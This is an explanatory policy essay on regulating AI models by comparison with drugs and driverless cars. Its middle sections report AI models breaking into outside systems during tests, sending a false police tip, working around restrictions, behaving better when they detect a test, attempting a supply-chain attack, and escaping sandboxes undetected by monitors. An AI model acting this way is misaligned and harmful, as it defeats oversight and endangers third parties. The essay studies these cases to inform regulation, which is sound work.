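A general-purpose AI model can write software, give medical advice and operate other programs. The lessons from drugs and cars carry over fairly well to hosted models, which run on computers their developers control, but poorly to models whose weights anyone can download. For both kinds, tests before release are less trustworthy than drug trials because the newest models often detect that they may be in a test.

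| | Drug | Driverless taxi | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count exposure? | Yes, from prescriptions | Yes, if the company reports miles | The developer can | Hardly |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes, slowly | Yes, within days | Yes, almost at once | No |
| Does it change after approval? | No | Yes | Yes | Only if a user alters it |
| Does it behave the same when tested? | Yes | Usually | Not reliably | Not reliably |
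| Can one fault affect every copy at once? | The same risk applies to each patient separately | Yes | Yes | Yes, and no single repair reaches them all |

### Counting use and finding harm

An AI developer can count conversations more easily than a drug company can count the doses patients take, but it is hard to decide which conversations to count. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. After finding a fourth incident, the company searched about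 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, roughly 2,500 times lower. Both figures are rough, since one incident can cover several transcripts. The first is much more informative because its denominator counts situations in which the harm could have happened, but a regulator that asked only for incidents per conversation would get the second.

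The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. A less serious case also took months to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

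In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so its recipients had no reason to raise an alarm. California suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash, but that crash left a pedestrian under a car and was much easier to notice than a false tip.

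Anthropic was running the models itself in these cases and had kept the logs. Detection will probably take longer when a customer runs the model, and nobody may ever notice misbehaviour by a downloaded one. But developers with logs also have an advantage over drug companies, which can't re-examine every dose. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it searched its old records and found no further cases as serious as the four. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so an outside check with a different model would be useful.

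Counting conversations also leaves out people who never use a model but depend on an organisation that does. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A water company's customers, for example, would be exposed to a failure of its AI system even if they had never used it.

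### Why nobody can recall released weights

The developer of a hosted model can ban a user, or restrict or retire the model for everyone at once. Once somebody has noticed a hazard, the developer could therefore correct it even more quickly than Waymo did with its software recall.

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the original file but not the copies that others have downloaded. It can release a safer version, but someone using the old one to write malware has no reason to switch. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

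This continuing harm belongs in the break-even rule as *K*, the harm that withdrawal can't reverse. In the worked example, a bad product causes 50 extra harmful events a month. If a fifth of these come from downloaded copies that people keep using for three years after the developer withdraws the model, *K* is 0.2 × 50 × 36 = 360 events. This is the level at which skipping a year of testing stopped being worthwhile, however quickly the developer acted.

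Releasing a model's weights also has a safety advantage. Researchers can test the same model that people are using, as the US government's testers did with DeepSeek, and the results hold as long as nobody alters the file. A hosted model can change after the test, as the software in driverless cars does.

A developer could get some of both benefits by offering a model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights months later. Common faults would then appear while the developer could still correct them. The delay would hold back researchers and businesses that need their own copy, so it makes most sense for models capable of serious harm.

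### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A patient's liver can't detect that it is in a drug trial and respond differently. Volkswagen's diesel software did detect emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, but only because engineers had written it to do so. AI models seem to get better at recognising tests as their general abilities improve, without anyone intending it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release. It warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

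A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave normally. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is.

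A small experiment suggests they might. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the main comparison uses a single artificial task. But if the result holds up, one routine update changed how far a safety test could be trusted.

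Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never mistakes ordinary use for one. The misbehaviour rate that testers measure is

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate in ordinary use)

If *a* were 90% (an invented figure), then with peralice's two rates testers would measure 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%, although the rate in ordinary use was 34%. A larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number, so the rule of three offers no protection here.

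A model can also become more dangerous when it believes a situation isn't real. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations, where the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

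It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Testers using a question bank like the one in China's filing tests would record the good answer and miss the attack. The incident also shows that a pre-market review can endanger people who never agreed to take part.

### Watching models after release

If tests before release are unreliable, monitoring models in use becomes more important. Developers often have a second AI system check what a model does, what it writes while reasoning, or both. AISI's results suggest that monitoring is getting harder too.

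In one experiment, AISI had models try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the public version should be harder to misuse, but the increase over earlier models is worrying.

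Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes it down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's article, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide.

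A regulator could ask developers to measure the same kinds of misbehaviour in tests and in an anonymised sample of real use. A large gap between the two results would show that the tests were misleading. Driverless-car regulators can already make this comparison, at least for companies that report crashes and mileage.

### When every copy has the same fault

Copies of a model share their faults, as Waymo's cars did when several drove into the same roadworks. Shared faults also limit what a test can establish. If a model passes 3,000 independent test questions, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the 3,000 questions are instead 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the test contains only 30 independent observations and the limit is one in ten.

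Competitors' models may have the same fault. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers, although it was most prominent in Mythos 5. When a regulator withdraws a drug, patients can usually switch to a different molecule, but users of a suspended AI model might move to one with much the same weakness, in which case the suspension would achieve little. It would be better to ask every company to show that its product doesn't have the fault, which American regulators failed to do after the San Francisco power cut.

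### What Amodei's proposals would speed up or slow down

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible American law for the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would rest on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

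Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders would lengthen time to permission, which is close to zero in the United States because developers need no federal permit. How much safety this adds depends on whether the testers can handle models that recognise when they are being tested. The embedded evaluators may help more, because they would have roughly an employee's access and could watch a model doing the company's ordinary work. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, which should shorten time to correction. In the Cruise case, the regulator had to rely on the company's own account.

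Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Power over internal use matters because Anthropic's incidents happened in tests and internal work, so a permit for public release would not have prevented them. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) supports the power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but expects disputed judgements because the science of assessing these risks is immature. The DMV has a similar problem with Waymo's freeway ban, although it knows which manoeuvre it wants to see.

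The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. The public could still get the model on time. The wait would delay the next generation of models and give people time to find faults in the new model before it influenced its successors.

Judging by Anthropic's own record, 90 days would be enough to find a fault that took as long to detect as the false police tip, and 60 days might be. Neither would be enough for a fault that took about seven months to find, as the January break-in did. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would have been too short for both. Amodei would let a government agency extend the period substantially, and these cases are a reason to allow that.

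Lifland likes the idea but thinks it delays too little. His group's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about three and a half to five months, though the ranges are very wide. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he doubts that one or two years are enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead during a pause. They disagree largely about how long the safety research will take, and the findings on drugs and cars provide no evidence on that.

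None of this is law yet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. VandeHei and Allen complain that no new laws had passed 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But 11 weeks is not long for a legislature, and even China took four months to turn its draft rules for generative AI into binding ones.

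### Europe's delay and America's lawsuits

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, and then postponed its duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of those dates is five years after the release of ChatGPT. These duties apply to AI used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The delay therefore mainly affects what people build with the models.

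Owens's argument that early rules can be wrong is a fair reason for some delay. But the EU has delayed only the duties, so companies can release products to the public in the meantime without meeting them. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026, four months after the amendment took effect. A narrow rule against an obvious harm seems much easier to bring in quickly.

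American authorities rely more on taking action after harm has occurred. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

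That month the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't have to wait for Congress.

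Lawsuits and investigations do not change time to permission. They can shorten time to correction if a company changes its product to avoid paying, but a final judgment may come years after the model is no longer in use. Under Shavell's tests, liability works better for some of these harms than for others. A family suing over a chatbot's advice may have the whole conversation as evidence, but must still prove that the advice caused the harm. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

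Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and thinks obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this and on letting states go further than federal law in most areas. Keeping liability seems right while pre-release tests are so uncertain, because a company that could escape it by passing a test would have less reason to look for faults the test misses.

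### Regulatory capture and resilience

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use can't. Another obstacle, the Axios reporter Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, is that few people trust the industry asking for oversight.

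Sacks is right that fixed costs are harder on small companies. An audit costing $1 million (an invented price) would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but would put many start-ups out of business. However, Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so a law could exempt smaller models with a capability threshold. China's division between filing and registration is comparable. But a small model can still be dangerous if people can download it and remove its safeguards. A threshold should therefore depend on what a model can do and whether its weights are public, rather than on the size of the company.

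In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection to relying on control of the models. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm, the most neglected. For example, if a hospital can work from paper records during a cyberattack, fewer patients will die, whichever model the attacker used.

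Resilience lowers the harm a bad model does each month, even when regulators cannot withdraw the model. This makes it most valuable for models whose weights have been released, where it is the best available protection. Slow organisational change might also limit exposure while people learn, as staged permission does. But Pendleton and colleagues think that adoption in critical infrastructure is already outpacing safeguards, and hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots without waiting for any organisation to change. Hospitals and water companies also need time and money to prepare, which is a reason to slow the most dangerous releases.
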